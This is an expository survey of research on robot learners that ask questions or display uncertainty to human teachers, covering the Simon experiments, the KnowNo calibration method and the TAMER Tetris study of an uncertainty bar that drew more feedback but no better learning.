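A recent experiment separates seeing that a robot has something wrong from knowing what it has wrong, two things the pilot mixed together. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people teach a robot arm to carry a mug by guiding it through the movement. The mug had to stay upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and people. The robot's initial demonstrations gave it too little information about one of these features.

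Each person taught under three conditions. In one, the robot only requested demonstrations. In another, it first carried out the movement it had learned so far. In the third, it first named the feature it was unsure about, for example by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". The experimenters made sure it always named the correct feature.

After watching the robot move, people often misidentified the feature it had failed to learn. When the robot named the feature, they overwhelmingly reported emphasising it in their demonstrations. The movement contained evidence of the problem, but people had to work out which feature was responsible, much as Simon's teachers had to guess why Simon had shrugged.

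The effect on learning is harder to interpret. Merker and colleagues measured how much the new demonstrations improved the robot's reward function, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible scores. The average change was +0.021 when the robot named the feature, −0.016 when it showed its movement, and −0.018 when it gave no guidance. But in the first case only, the algorithm assumed that people had concentrated on the feature in doubt and weighted their demonstrations accordingly. Without this weighting, demonstrations given after the robot named the feature also made the reward function slightly worse (−0.017). When the weighting was applied in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant.

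Naming the feature changed what people attended to, but the robot benefited only when its algorithm took this change into account. Five people preferred having the feature named, five preferred seeing the movement, and two preferred no guidance. Some of those who chose the movement said it gave them something concrete to correct.

### The teachers who understood wanted more control

Both people who understood Simon's queries wanted a more active role in the lesson. The one who followed every request was glad the robot could work out what it needed, and came to trust it more over time. But this person became sceptical when the requests stopped, and asked Simon many test questions. They also added examples it had not requested, "just in case", which helps explain why 12.19% of their examples were uninformative.

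The queries seemed inefficient to the person who caught on later, because they changed only one piece at a time. This person knew their own memory was limited and wanted to trust Simon's choices, but sometimes felt like "disobeying" and sometimes gave in out of pity.

The complaint about efficiency was justified. Cakmak gives a formula for this kind of task. If r of the n attributes matter, a learner that chooses its own queries needs n + 1 examples, provided the first is positive. An ideal teacher needs r + 2, or n + 1 if that is smaller. For house, four of the nine attributes matter, so the learner needs 10 examples and the ideal teacher needs 6. The teacher saves examples by showing two houses that differ in every irrelevant attribute, then one counterexample for each attribute that matters. Simon could not request the second house in one step, because both pieces have to change.

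The two people who saw no signals wished that Simon could ask questions, or that they could ask it what it did not understand. Chao and colleagues concluded that a robot learner should sometimes lead and sometimes follow. Later in 2010, Cakmak and colleagues had 24 people try different ways of sharing control with Simon. This experiment did not retest the gestures on their own, because Simon spoke its requests and the experimenter explained them beforehand.

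## Questions in words: when to ask and how much to say

In the full experiment after the pilot, Simon asked its questions aloud, such as "Can you replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle?" It still looked towards the right group of pieces and lit its ears in the right colour, but people no longer had to decode these cues. This let Cakmak and colleagues study two questions the pilot had left open: whether a robot that requests examples learns more from ordinary people, and how often it should make requests.

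### Four ways to share a lesson

Twenty-four people each taught Simon four concepts. The task was a little simpler than in the pilot. Each pair of shapes had six attributes instead of nine, because it no longer counted whether the two pieces matched, and every concept fixed three of the six. A house, for instance, was now any pink triangle above any square. Each concept came with its own mode of questioning:

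- No questions (house): the teacher chose every example.
- A question every turn (snowman): whenever the teacher labelled a pair, Simon requested another.
- Questions under set conditions (alien): Simon made a request only after an uninformative example, or once more than 80% of all possible pairs had become uninformative.
- Questions by invitation (ice cream): Simon made a request only if the teacher said "Simon, do you have any questions?"

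(In her thesis, Cakmak gives stricter conditions for the alien lesson: two uninformative examples in a row, or fewer than 2.17% of pairs still informative, which is 12 of the 552.)

Before the first lesson with questions, the experimenter explained how the requests worked and told people they could ignore them. After each lesson, people estimated how well Simon had learned and rated who had been in control, from 1 (entirely the teacher) to 7 (entirely Simon).

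| Mode | Accuracy (F1) | Taught the exact concept | Teachers' estimate | Time | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No questions | 77.8% | 6 of 24 | 88.1% | 6.8 min | 2.50 |
| Every turn | 100% | 24 of 24 | 95.3% | 5.5 min | 4.46 |
| Set conditions | 98.6% | 23 of 24 | 94.3% | 5.7 min | 3.25 |
| By invitation | 97.5% | 20 of 24 | 91.4% | 6.3 min | 3.25 |

A teacher had taught the exact concept once the correct rule was the only one left in the version space. Three quarters of the teachers stopped before that point when the robot asked no questions, but nearly all reached it when the robot did ask. The three question modes did not differ significantly from one another.

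Cakmak's formula gives seven examples here for a learner that chooses its own queries and five for an ideal teacher. When Simon asked a question every turn, it learned the exact concept after an average of 8.3 labelled examples. The six people who taught it successfully without questions used an average of 10.7, about twice the ideal teacher's five.

Some of the improvement may have come from practice rather than the questions, because the no-question lesson always came before the lessons in which Simon asked them. Cakmak and colleagues also used a different concept for each mode, so a difference between modes could be a difference between concepts, such as houses and snowmen. They varied the order of the three question modes, which balanced the effect of practice among those three, but each mode was still tied to one concept. A second no-question lesson at the end would have helped separate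 the effect of practice from that of the questions.

Still, practice is unlikely to explain a jump from 6 successes to at least 20. Once Simon has seen one positive example, each informative query halves the number of remaining rules, so a teacher who keeps answering will narrow them to one. The small differences among the question modes are much less reliable.

### Why the questions saved no time

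Lessons with questions were slightly but not significantly shorter on average, and people gave roughly as many uninformative examples in every mode. The main reason is that people in the three question modes kept teaching after Simon had learned the concept. They underestimated Simon's accuracy, with a mental model discrepancy of between −0.04 and −0.06. In the no-question mode, people overestimated it, with a discrepancy of +0.10, and stopped too early, so the lessons came out at similar lengths. If everyone had continued the no-question lesson until Simon knew the concept, it would presumably have taken the longest.

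Teachers could tell from a request that something was missing, but it was harder to interpret when the requests stopped. When Simon asked only under set conditions, it could be silent because it had learned everything or because those conditions had not arisen. One teacher found it "confusing to determine whether he had learnt enough". In the invited mode, teachers could ask Simon whether it had questions, and one said it was "very clear when Simon has no questions". But on average, teachers underestimated Simon most in that mode, so many of them either didn't ask at the right moment or didn't take the answer as a sign to stop.

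Cakmak and colleagues concluded that the robot needed a better way to show when it had finished. The program already tracked the version space, so it had the information it needed. The robot could have said "Only one rule is left," which summarizes the whole hypothesis space in very little detail but would probably have been enough to show that it had finished.

People may not have overestimated Simon's accuracy in the no-question mode. The survey asked what percentage of future objects Simon would identify correctly, but the researchers compared the answers with its F1 score. Only 16 of the 552 pairs are houses, so a robot with an F1 score of 78% gets about 98% of all pairs right. If people answered the question literally, their average estimate of 88% may even have been too low. Still, people clearly stopped early, since 18 of them left Simon without the exact concept.

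### Who runs the lesson

Even when Simon made a request every turn, the average control rating was close to the midpoint of the scale. In their comments, some people were pleased that they didn't have to think, while others felt unnecessary, lost track of what they were teaching, or said they had turned their brains off. Chao and colleagues had blamed this kind of passivity for the poor teaching in the pilot. Here the passivity did no visible harm, because people understood the requests and the requests covered everything Simon still had to learn.

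People liked the invited mode best. They rated their enjoyment of it at 6.04 out of 7 on average, against 4.92 without questions and 5.46 in the other two modes. When they had to choose between invited questions and questions under set conditions, two thirds chose invited questions. However, four of 24 people failed to teach the exact concept in the invited mode, more than in either of the other question modes. Some commented that when they forgot to invite questions, the lesson became too much like the one without any.

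Teachers answered 79% of the robot Simon's requests when it asked every turn, 69% when it asked under set conditions, and 66% when they had invited the question themselves. Cakmak and colleagues had expected people to comply more readily with a robot that asked less.

Compliance was lower overall under set conditions partly because more of Simon's requests were uninformative. Simon could still change only one piece per request, so to get to a pair in which both were different, it sometimes had to ask for an intermediate pair whose label it already knew. These uninformative requests made up about 7% of the total in the every-turn mode and 26% under set conditions, where Simon often waited until few informative pairs were left. For each kind of request taken separately, compliance was higher under set conditions. People answered 84% of the informative requests in the every-turn mode and 87%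 under set conditions, compared with 9% and 17% of the uninformative ones.

People were good at spotting useless questions. Some did it by testing Simon on the pair it had asked for and finding that it already knew the answer. Cakmak and colleagues warn that such questions may make people less willing to answer the useful ones. They also suspect that teachers who have run the lesson from the start are reluctant to hand over control later, and that even an informative question can seem out of place if it interrupts the teacher's plan.

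### What to add to a question

Cakmak notes that even willing teachers occasionally gave wrong answers in the pilot, and that Simon then needed extra examples to make up for the mistakes. One way to prevent such errors is to put more information in the question. In the lesson about "red", the learner could simply ask "Does this belong?" It could also add context by saying what it perceives ("I see a large red square"), then give its guess ("I think it doesn't belong") and its uncertainty ("but I'm not sure").

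Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso (2009), in *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses*, studied additions of this kind. Rosenthal and Dey (2010), in *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data*, examined programs that ask people to label data. They collected five features of such questions from earlier systems: the program's uncertainty, the amount of context, the level of that context, a predicted answer, and a request for feedback. In one study, people labelled records of their own activities. In the other, people sorted a stranger's emails into folders and judged how interruptible strangers were at work.

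Cakmak summarizes this research as showing that context, uncertainty and the robot's intentions all helped people answer more accurately, but to different degrees. The task probably matters too. People who label their own activities mainly need a reminder of what they were doing, whereas someone who sorts a stranger's email has to work out the answer. Simon's teachers had the concept in mind and the pair in front of them, so extra context could add little.

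*Ask The Right Question* (Goodwin, 2012) describes two later experiments by the same researchers in which people had their own timed task and could ignore the robot. In one, the robot led them through a building and could ask for help finding a room. People took more care over their answers when the robot expressed uncertainty, but did not seem aware that it had been uncertain. If this secondhand account is right, expressing uncertainty can improve a person's answers without improving their mental model of the robot.

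Two experiments compared combinations of context, the robot's guess, its uncertainty, and feedback about its sensors. The same combination produced the most accurate answers in both, and it did better than the one that specialists in human-robot interaction had picked in advance.

The person answering may also be unsure. *A Context-Assisted, Semi-Automated Activity Recall Interface Allowing Uncertainty* (Le, Potter and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that gives people context as they label their own activities and lets them record their doubts. A robot that accepts only yes or no would record an unsure answer as a definite label.

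### Three kinds of question

So far, Simon had asked only for labels. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) compared three kinds of query for a robot that learns movements. In a label query, the robot performs a movement and asks whether it is correct. In a demonstration query, it sets up a starting position and asks the person to guide its arm from there. In a feature query, it asks a general question about one aspect of the task.

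To learn what people ask when they are the learners, the researchers first had twelve participants watch two video demonstrations of each of four unfamiliar tasks, such as stacking coloured shapes in a certain way, and then question the experimenter. Participants asked about 41 questions each. On average, 82% were feature queries, 14% label queries and 4% demonstration queries. Most were yes-or-no questions, and people often held up an object or acted out a movement to show what they meant.

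The wording of people's questions also showed how sure they were. "Can I use other colours?" is neutral, but "I turn it clockwise, right?" shows that the speaker expects a yes. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that a robot could word its questions the same way to show its confidence in a prediction. This would add detail to a question with a single word.

In their other experiment, 18 people taught Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour soda, and answered two scripted questions about each. The examples below come from Georgia Tech, which worded all three kinds of query for the salt task:

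| Query | Example | Time to ask | Time to answer | Voted smartest | Voted easiest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label | "Can I pour salt like this?" | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 3 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Demonstration | "Can you show me how to pour salt from here?" | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 2 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Feature | "Can I pour salt from any height?" | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 13 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

Label and feature queries took about 17 seconds each in total, and demonstration queries about 31. The vote on which questions were smartest was statistically significant, but the vote on ease was not, and people did not agree at all about which questions gave the robot the most information. Feature queries were the ones people misunderstood, and the experimenter had to repeat them for several participants, none of whom were native English speakers.

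Cakmak and Thomaz recommend that robots use mainly feature queries, but their experiment can't show that robots learn more from them, because they did not measure what Simon learned and again paired each kind of query with a single task. In the lesson about "red", a feature query would give the robot no more information than the best question about an object. "Does size matter?" splits the four remaining rules two against two, so either question is worth one bit. The feature query saves the work of finding the object and putting it on the table, and it also tells the teacher which feature is in doubt.

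Yes-or-no answers left out some of what the teachers knew. One person explained afterwards that their "yes" to a way of pouring cereal applied only to a full box. Another found that the answer to the question about pouring heights depended on the circumstances. People gave short answers partly because they doubted Simon would understand longer ones.

### Setting the threshold for a question

A robot also needs a rule for when to ask. *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes a simple one. The robot, CoBot, accompanied visitors to meetings in a university building and asked for help when its estimated ability to carry out the next step fell below a threshold. CoBot represented its position as a large set of guesses, and one of its two measures was the share of guesses that called for the same next move,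 such as turning or driving on. The researchers set the threshold for this measure at 1, so the robot counted as uncertain even if 99 guesses out of 100 agreed, much as a single opposing vote had made Simon shrug in the pilot. A designer can lower such a threshold to reduce the number of questions, but cannot tell from its value alone how often the robot will then go wrong.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, derive the threshold from the success rate the user wants. Their method, KnowNo, is for robots that plan with a large language model. Given an instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave", the model proposes four next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model scores each option between 0 and 1, and the program keeps every option whose score reaches the threshold. If exactly one is left, the robot carries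 it out, and if several are left, it asks a person to choose among them.

The threshold comes from practice scenarios for which the designers know the right option. Suppose there are nine, and the model gave the right option these scores, from highest to lowest:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10

With N scenarios and an acceptable failure rate ε, the rule is to count down the scores to place (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For nine scenarios and a success rate of 80%, that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.30. Suppose the robot then faces two bowls, and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.48, the metal bowl 0.35, and the other three options a total of 0.17. Both bowls reach 0.30, so the robot asks which one the person means. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and the model had scored it at 0.85, the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

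For a success rate of 90%, the count goes to the ninth place and the threshold drops to 0.10. The robot would then ask even if the plastic bowl scored 0.75 and the metal bowl 0.15, where before it would have acted on its own. A higher success rate therefore requires the user to answer more questions.

The method works because a new scenario of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a ranking with the nine old ones. In eight of those places, the right option scores at least 0.30 and stays in the set. This holds even if the model's scores are poor. If the model often gives the right option a low score, the threshold will be low too, so the robot asks more often instead of failing more often. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios and a stricter calculation, which gives 99% assurance that the threshold from those scenarios is good enough. For tasks with several steps,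 they calibrated on the lowest score the right option received at any step. In their experiments, KnowNo reached the chosen success rates with 10 to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the practice scenarios and the person answers correctly. The research on wording shows that people can't be assumed to answer correctly. If a robot asks for help in 40 cases out of 100 and people choose wrongly in a tenth of those, it can lose up to four successes. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* proposes an algorithm that a robot can use to estimate how reliable its helpers are.

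Each KnowNo question concerns a single prediction and lists the remaining options without their scores, so the person doesn't learn that one bowl was nearly ruled out. People tend to prefer a list of options to a question about one of them, even when the single question would be quicker. But a list can suggest something untrue. A robot that asks "the plastic bowl or the metal one?" implies that either would be safe in the microwave. Jackson and Williams, in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, point out that a question generated automatically in this way can even misrepresent the robot's moral dispositions.

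KnowNo also differs from Simon's lessons in that the person's answer determines the robot's next step but doesn't change the language model, so the robot may ask the same question again later.

### What people make of being asked

Asking only when necessary can save time if the end of the task is obvious. IEEE Spectrum's *Robot Knows the Right Question to Ask When It's Confused* describes a 2017 experiment in which Brown University researchers had people use speech and pointing to ask a Baxter robot for objects. The robot never asked a question in a third of the trials, always asked in another third, and in the rest asked only when its program determined that it needed to. Asking selectively was faster than always asking, whether the objects were close together or far apart. It was also more accurate than never asking when the objects were close together, which made pointing ambiguous. When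 they were far apart, there was no significant difference in accuracy. The end of the task was obvious because people could see whether the robot had brought the right object.

Some researchers now lower a robot's score when it asks questions. *PACT* (2026), which concerns robots that give continuing assistance, divides accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks a question at every other step scores 0.9/1.5 = 0.60, less than the 0.65 scored by a robot that is right 65% of the time but never asks. The formula counts every question as one extra step, whether the answer takes three seconds or 24, and whether the mistake it prevents is trivial or would start a fire in the microwave. It is convenient for comparing programs, but it does not measure how people feel about the questions.

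In *EgoAsk* (2026), people taught a household robot about their own objects in three ways: they led the teaching themselves, the robot questioned them after the task, or the robot used the study's own method of questioning. When the robot asked questions, people felt less need to keep checking what it might still be missing, but their overall workload was almost the same in all three conditions (3.13, 3.01 and 3.09 on a seven-point scale). Eleven of the 18 people ranked the study's own method first, five preferred questions after the task, and two preferred to lead.

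So questions seem to relieve people of watching for gaps, without making the lesson easier overall. People can safely leave that job to the robot only if its questions cover the gaps. *EgoAsk* also tried to measure how hard people found it to recall the situation a question referred to, which would matter most for questions asked after the task. But the items for this barely correlated with one another, so they can't show how hard recall was.

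These experiments also don't show how quickly people tire of questions. Merker and colleagues measured workload in their study with the robot arm and found it low throughout, with a slight tendency to be lowest when the robot showed the movement it had learned. They note that participants were under no time pressure, and that it would take more strenuous tasks to reveal any difference.

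## The Tetris study: a bar graph of uncertainty that drew more feedback and worse training

A robot that asks questions determines when its teacher has to pay attention. It could also display its uncertainty all the time and let the teacher decide when to help. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) tested this with a program that learned to play Tetris. Li and colleagues published a fuller analysis of the experiment in 2015. People who saw a graph of the program's uncertainty gave it several times as much feedback as people who saw no graph, but their programs cleared fewer lines on average. The increase in feedback is fairly well supported, while the drop in lines cleared could easily be due to chance.

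### Learning to predict a person's reward

The program learned through TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Bradley Knox, one of the study's authors, had developed with Peter Stone. The teacher watches the learner act and presses one key for good (+1) or another for bad (−1). Several presses in a row make the signal stronger. The learner uses these presses to build a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how much reward the teacher will give for action a in situation s. The learner always picks the action with the highest predicted reward.

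In the Tetris study, an action was the final placement of a falling piece. Suppose the learner predicts a reward of 0.6 for laying a piece flat on the left, 0.2 for standing it up on the right, and −0.4 for covering a hole, so it lays the piece flat. If the teacher presses "bad" once, the learner adjusts its function to move its prediction for this placement from 0.6 towards −1. The adjustment also changes its predictions for similar placements, because the learner represents each placement by 46 numbers, such as changes in the column heights and in the number of holes.

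Unlike Sophie's program, TAMER ignores later rewards, on the grounds that a person judging a placement has already considered how it will affect the rest of the game.

In this version of TAMER, the learner learned nothing from a placement if the teacher pressed no key. A teacher with no opinion about a placement therefore did best to press no key, because an arbitrary key press would have taught the learner something arbitrary.

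### Two graphs and a formula

One group of teachers saw only the game. A second group also saw a bar graph of uncertainty above the board. A pink bar showed the learner's uncertainty about the piece it was about to place. Once the piece landed, the bar turned dark blue and its height changed to reflect any feedback the teacher had just given. A new pink bar then appeared for the next piece. The axis was labeled only "high" and "low" so that teachers would compare bars instead of reading values.

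The third group saw a graph that looked much the same but showed performance. Each bar's height was the number of lines cleared in one game.

The program calculated uncertainty from three distances:

U = 0.55 d₁ + 0.30 d₂ + 0.15 d₃

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances from the current situation to the three most similar situations in which the learner had already received feedback. The program calculated each distance by squaring the difference between the two situations on every feature, adding the squares and taking the square root.

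Suppose the three distances are 2, 4 and 10. Then U = 1.1 + 1.2 + 1.5 = 3.8. When the teacher presses a key, the current situation joins the list of situations with feedback. Its distance from itself is 0, so the three nearest distances become 0, 2 and 4, and U falls to 0 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. U falls by the same amount whether the teacher pressed "good" or "bad", and whether or not that judgement was right.

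Li and colleagues chose this measure because they expected it to draw as much feedback as possible. The learning algorithm never used the measure, so the graph could affect learning only by changing what the teacher did.

### More key presses, but no clear change in skill

Seventy people from more than ten countries signed up online. The researchers dropped 19 who never started or who came back under the wrong ID, which left 16 without a graph, 19 with the uncertainty graph and 16 with the performance graph. Participants could train their learners as often as they liked for seven days. Afterwards, each learner played 20 games without its teacher.

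| Compared with no graph | Uncertainty graph | Performance graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training time | 128% more (p = 0.05) | 220% more (p < 0.02) |
| Pieces placed in training | 274% more (p = 0.076) | 565% more (p < 0.01) |
| Key presses | 390% more (p = 0.016) | 165% more (p = 0.034) |
| Lines cleared per game afterwards (926.5 without a graph) | 645.1 (p = 0.24) | 1,241.8 (p = 0.27) |

(The 2015 article words the same increases as "3.9 times more" and so on, so "390% more" may mean either 4.9 or 3.9 times as much.)

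Both graphs kept people training for longer, but the two groups gave feedback at different rates. For each piece placed, people with the uncertainty graph pressed the keys roughly 30 to 40% more often than people without a graph, while people with the performance graph pressed them less than half as often. Some of that gap reflects the length of the training, because teachers usually give most of their feedback early.

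All the tests were one-tailed. With two-tailed tests, the increase in key presses is still significant for the uncertainty graph (p = 0.032) but narrowly misses significance for the performance graph (p = 0.068).

The results for lines cleared are much weaker. Li and colleagues had predicted that both graphs would improve the learner, but learners trained with the uncertainty graph cleared fewer lines, and a one-tailed test is of little use for judging a result opposite to the prediction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.48. The reported figures imply that the true effect of the uncertainty graph could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,100 fewer lines to 500 more.

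Li and colleagues point out that the uncertainty group did worse throughout training, not only at the end. But every point on that group's performance curve comes from the same 19 learners, so several poor teachers could have lowered the whole curve. The 2013 paper reports that the differences are not significant. The abstract of the 2015 article omits this and states that performance increased only with the performance graph, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

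In the experiment, several times as much feedback brought no detectable improvement. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the volume and quality of feedback as separate properties, with quality depending partly on whether feedback is correct and well timed. The uncertainty graph raised the volume, but timing may be one reason the extra feedback did not help. The learners made all their progress in about the first 600 pieces, while people with the graph kept giving a lot of feedback for thousands of pieces after that.

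An earlier experiment by Knox and others, which Li and colleagues summarise, had a similar result. The learners were designed to play worse whenever their teachers' feedback became sparse. People gave more feedback overall, but the learners still performed worse.

### "You get what you measure"

Li and colleagues explain their results with a management saying, "you get what you measure". People who see a number tend to work on improving it and neglect other goals. Teachers who saw the number of lines cleared tried to increase it, and teachers who saw uncertainty tried to lower the bar. The quickest way to lower it was to press a key for every piece, no matter which key.

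The researchers looked for support in the situations where people gave feedback, using principal component analysis, which condenses many measurements into a few combined ones. The first component mostly reflected the stack's height and number of holes. The second reflected whether the stack was highest in the middle ("n-shaped") or at the sides ("u-shaped"). After the first 600 pieces, people with the performance graph gave feedback mainly on fairly level stacks. People with the uncertainty graph gave feedback on a much wider range of stacks. They often gave it on n-shaped ones, which Li and colleagues thought was unlikely to help the learner. Within the uncertainty group, teachers whose feedback was more focused had better learners.

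This fits the explanation, but the plots are hard to interpret. The researchers drew a coloured dot for each situation with feedback on top of black dots for those without, so a group that gives several times as much feedback will seem to cover a wider area even if it is no less selective. A learner that plays badly also builds odd stacks, so poor play could have caused the odd feedback rather than the reverse. The 2015 article partly addresses the second problem by reporting that the pattern of feedback began to differ after about 300 pieces, when the learners in all three groups should still have been playing similarly.

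According to the introduction to the 2013 paper, feedback was much less selective in both of the other groups, including the one without a graph. If so, unselective feedback alone can't explain why the uncertainty group did worse than the group without a graph.

The other support comes from a simulation. Li and colleagues took the recorded lessons of the 16 people who had seen no graph. They added a random "good" or "bad", with a fixed probability, to each placement that had received no feedback, as a teacher might do just to lower the uncertainty bar. They trained ten new learners on each teacher's altered lessons and repeated this for several probabilities.

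The more random feedback Li and colleagues added, the lower the average uncertainty became and the worse the learners played. At a probability of 25%, both figures came close to those of the real uncertainty group. After the first 400 pieces, however, the real group's uncertainty was lower than in the 25% simulation, and 50% fitted better. They suggest that once the learner had stopped improving, teachers turned even more of their attention to the bar.

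So distracted teachers could have produced a result like the real one. The simulation can't show that they did, because the researchers picked the 25% after seeing which value matched. The drop in performance they were matching may also be due to sampling chance. Other kinds of poor feedback might have fitted equally well, such as honest but mistaken judgements about placements that people would normally have given no feedback on.

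In the uncertainty group, people who scored higher on empathy in the questionnaire tended to train worse learners (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). The researchers had expected the opposite. Perhaps the more empathetic teachers felt a greater urge to relieve the learner's uncertainty. But the correlation seems to involve only about 13 people, and it is one of 24 that the researchers tested, so it would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

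### Did the graph show the wrong thing?

A rival explanation is that the graph measured uncertainty poorly. It showed teachers how much feedback the learner had received in similar situations. This is usually called data coverage, and it can differ a good deal from the learner's uncertainty about what to do.

The graph was supposed to show the learner's uncertainty about its chosen action, but the formula compares only situations and does not include the action. Suppose a teacher praises a placement and later punishes the same placement in an almost identical situation. The learner now has contradictory evidence, but the bar is low because the learner has plenty of feedback from similar situations. The bar can also be high when feedback would change nothing, for example when the stack looks unlike any before it but the learner already correctly predicts that one placement is far better than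 the rest.

The choice of features may have made matters worse. The 46 features are 23 measurements of the stack and their squares. The square of a column's height rises by 5 when the column grows from 2 blocks to 3, but by 21 when it grows from 10 to 11. The published formula doesn't rescale the features, and the average uncertainty in the study was above 100, which suggests that the squares dominated. If so, the bar would have tended to rise when the stack was tall and uneven, often when the game was nearly lost. Teachers who followed the bar would have given a lot of feedback on hopeless positions.

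A better measure of uncertainty might be based on how close the learner's options are, as Sophie's gaze was. One key press can change what the learner does next time if the two best placements have predicted rewards of 0.50 and 0.48, but probably not if the predictions are 0.90 and 0.10. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar measure, entropy, which is highest when the options are equally likely. The learner in that study requests feedback only on its most uncertain actions, and it learned significantly faster, particularly in settings without randomness. But the feedback was simulated, so the study couldn't test whether people would give feedback just to lower an uncertainty bar.

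With human teachers, changing the measure would solve only part of the problem. Suppose that a key press moves a prediction three tenths of the way towards +1 or −1, and that the learner chooses the placement at 0.50 over the one at 0.48. Pressing "good" would raise the chosen placement's prediction to 0.65, and pressing "bad" would lower it to 0.05. Either way, the two predictions would end up further apart (ignoring any effect on the second), so a bar that showed near-ties would fall after any key press too. Such a bar would direct teachers to situations where their feedback matters more, but a careless press would also do more damage there.

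Both explanations can therefore be true. The measure pointed teachers to the wrong places, and the display rewarded them for pressing a key without thinking. To separate these effects, researchers could compare a measure based on coverage with one based on near-ties, and a bar that falls after each key press with one that changes only after the learner is tested. The 2013 paper proposed trying other measures of uncertainty and building uncertainty into the learning algorithm.

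### Leaderboards instead of uncertainty

The group's next experiments built on the performance graph and had no uncertainty graph. Li, Hung and colleagues (2014), in *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents*, moved the Tetris task to Facebook. Some of the 85 participants saw their own learner's results and a leaderboard that compared their learner with those of their friends and other players. These participants trained for longer, and their learners did better.

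Some also received notifications about their ranking when they were not using the app. According to the 2014 paper, the notifications led to more training but no further improvement in the learners. In the abstract of the journal version, *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2017) report that they also improved learning.

Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2016) later ran a much larger study, *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*, in which 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum trained a program to play a version of the video game Super Mario. Learners did significantly better when their teachers could see how they ranked against others (p = 0.035), and the best teachers benefited most. The study tested competition rather than a plain performance graph, but it supports the idea that if people work on whatever number they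 see, it helps to show them one that goes up only when the learner gets better.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes a related result with people who chose between reward functions for a learner instead of writing feedback. When they saw only the functions, 55% did no better than random at picking the ones that would improve the learner. A score for how well each function matched the intended goal helped most participants. Nearly three quarters preferred a version that added visual detail to the score, although the extra material seems to have just slowed down some people who needed little help.

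A performance measure, such as a graph of lines cleared, can also show teachers when their feedback hasn't helped. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that people tend to assume a learner has improved after their feedback, though it may be no better or even worse. A falling uncertainty bar seems to confirm this assumption.

### Uncertainty displays that helped

The best recent evidence in favour of showing uncertainty comes from a study of people correcting labels for a vision system. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people photographs of street traffic in which a program had drawn a box around each car, cyclist or pedestrian, and asked them to make the boxes fit tightly. For half of the people, the border of each box ranged from blue to red according to how unsure the program was about the box's position.

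The researchers scored each box by its overlap with the correct one (the area the two share, divided by the total area they cover). The program's own boxes scored 86.9%. People raised this to 88.28% without colours and 88.98% with them, so the improvement was about 50% larger with colours. People with colours also took 7.2% less time per image. The gain in quality is better supported than the gain in speed, which is not significant in a two-tailed analysis (p = 0.086). Both gains came mainly from the harder images.

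The colours made people more likely to adjust the doubtful boxes and leave alone those that were already well placed, reversing the pattern seen without them. This partly answers whether teachers would spend less time on an example if they saw that the machine had little uncertainty about it, a question that *A Framework for Interactive Knowledge-Aided Machine Teaching* (2022) had left open.

Several differences from the Tetris study could explain why the display helped this time. The colour showed uncertainty about the decision the person had to check, and the researchers had calibrated it so that more uncertainty meant larger errors. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, which gave them a reason to care about the boxes rather than the colours. Nobody could lower the program's uncertainty with a careless correction, because the program did not learn during the study. The lack of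 learning also limits what we can conclude about teaching. Better labels should help a vision system, but Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues did not retrain theirs to find out.

The evidence is thinner for learners that do update. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten specialists compared a learner's attempts both in pairs and in an interface that let them compare whole groups and suggested what to look at next. In seven of the ten sessions, the group interface produced the better learner after the same feedback time. The sample is too small for statistical significance, and the two interfaces differed in much more than the suggestions.

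Even a signal that draws attention to the right place can take attention away from other places. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues warn that people may take a blue border as a sign that a box is correct and stop checking it, which is safe only if the program's uncertainty is well calibrated. Merker and colleagues found something similar with the robot arm that named the feature it was unsure of. The experimenters had reminded people of all four goals before each round, but after the robot said it was uncertain about the laptop, for example, people's demonstrations became less consistent on the features it had not mentioned.

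## A robot that looks where it expects the object to go

A robot can also signal what it expects the teacher to do in the current example. In experiments from 2019, Huang and colleagues had people sort objects into bins while the learner watched. Whenever the person chose an object, the learner showed which bin it expected the object to go into. The person knew the right bin, so each example also tested the learner without interrupting the lesson. Sophie's gaze, by contrast, showed the learner's own next action.

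The aim was a signal that leaves the teacher in charge. A glance at a bin shows a single prediction, and its speed can show how sure the robot is. The glance doesn't disrupt the lesson, whereas a robot that asks questions takes over part of it, and one that performs the task to show what it has learned interrupts it.

### From a belief to a glance

The robot's hypotheses are reward functions. Each one scores the possible bins for an object by how well they match it, for example in distance, colour and shape:

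R(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a)

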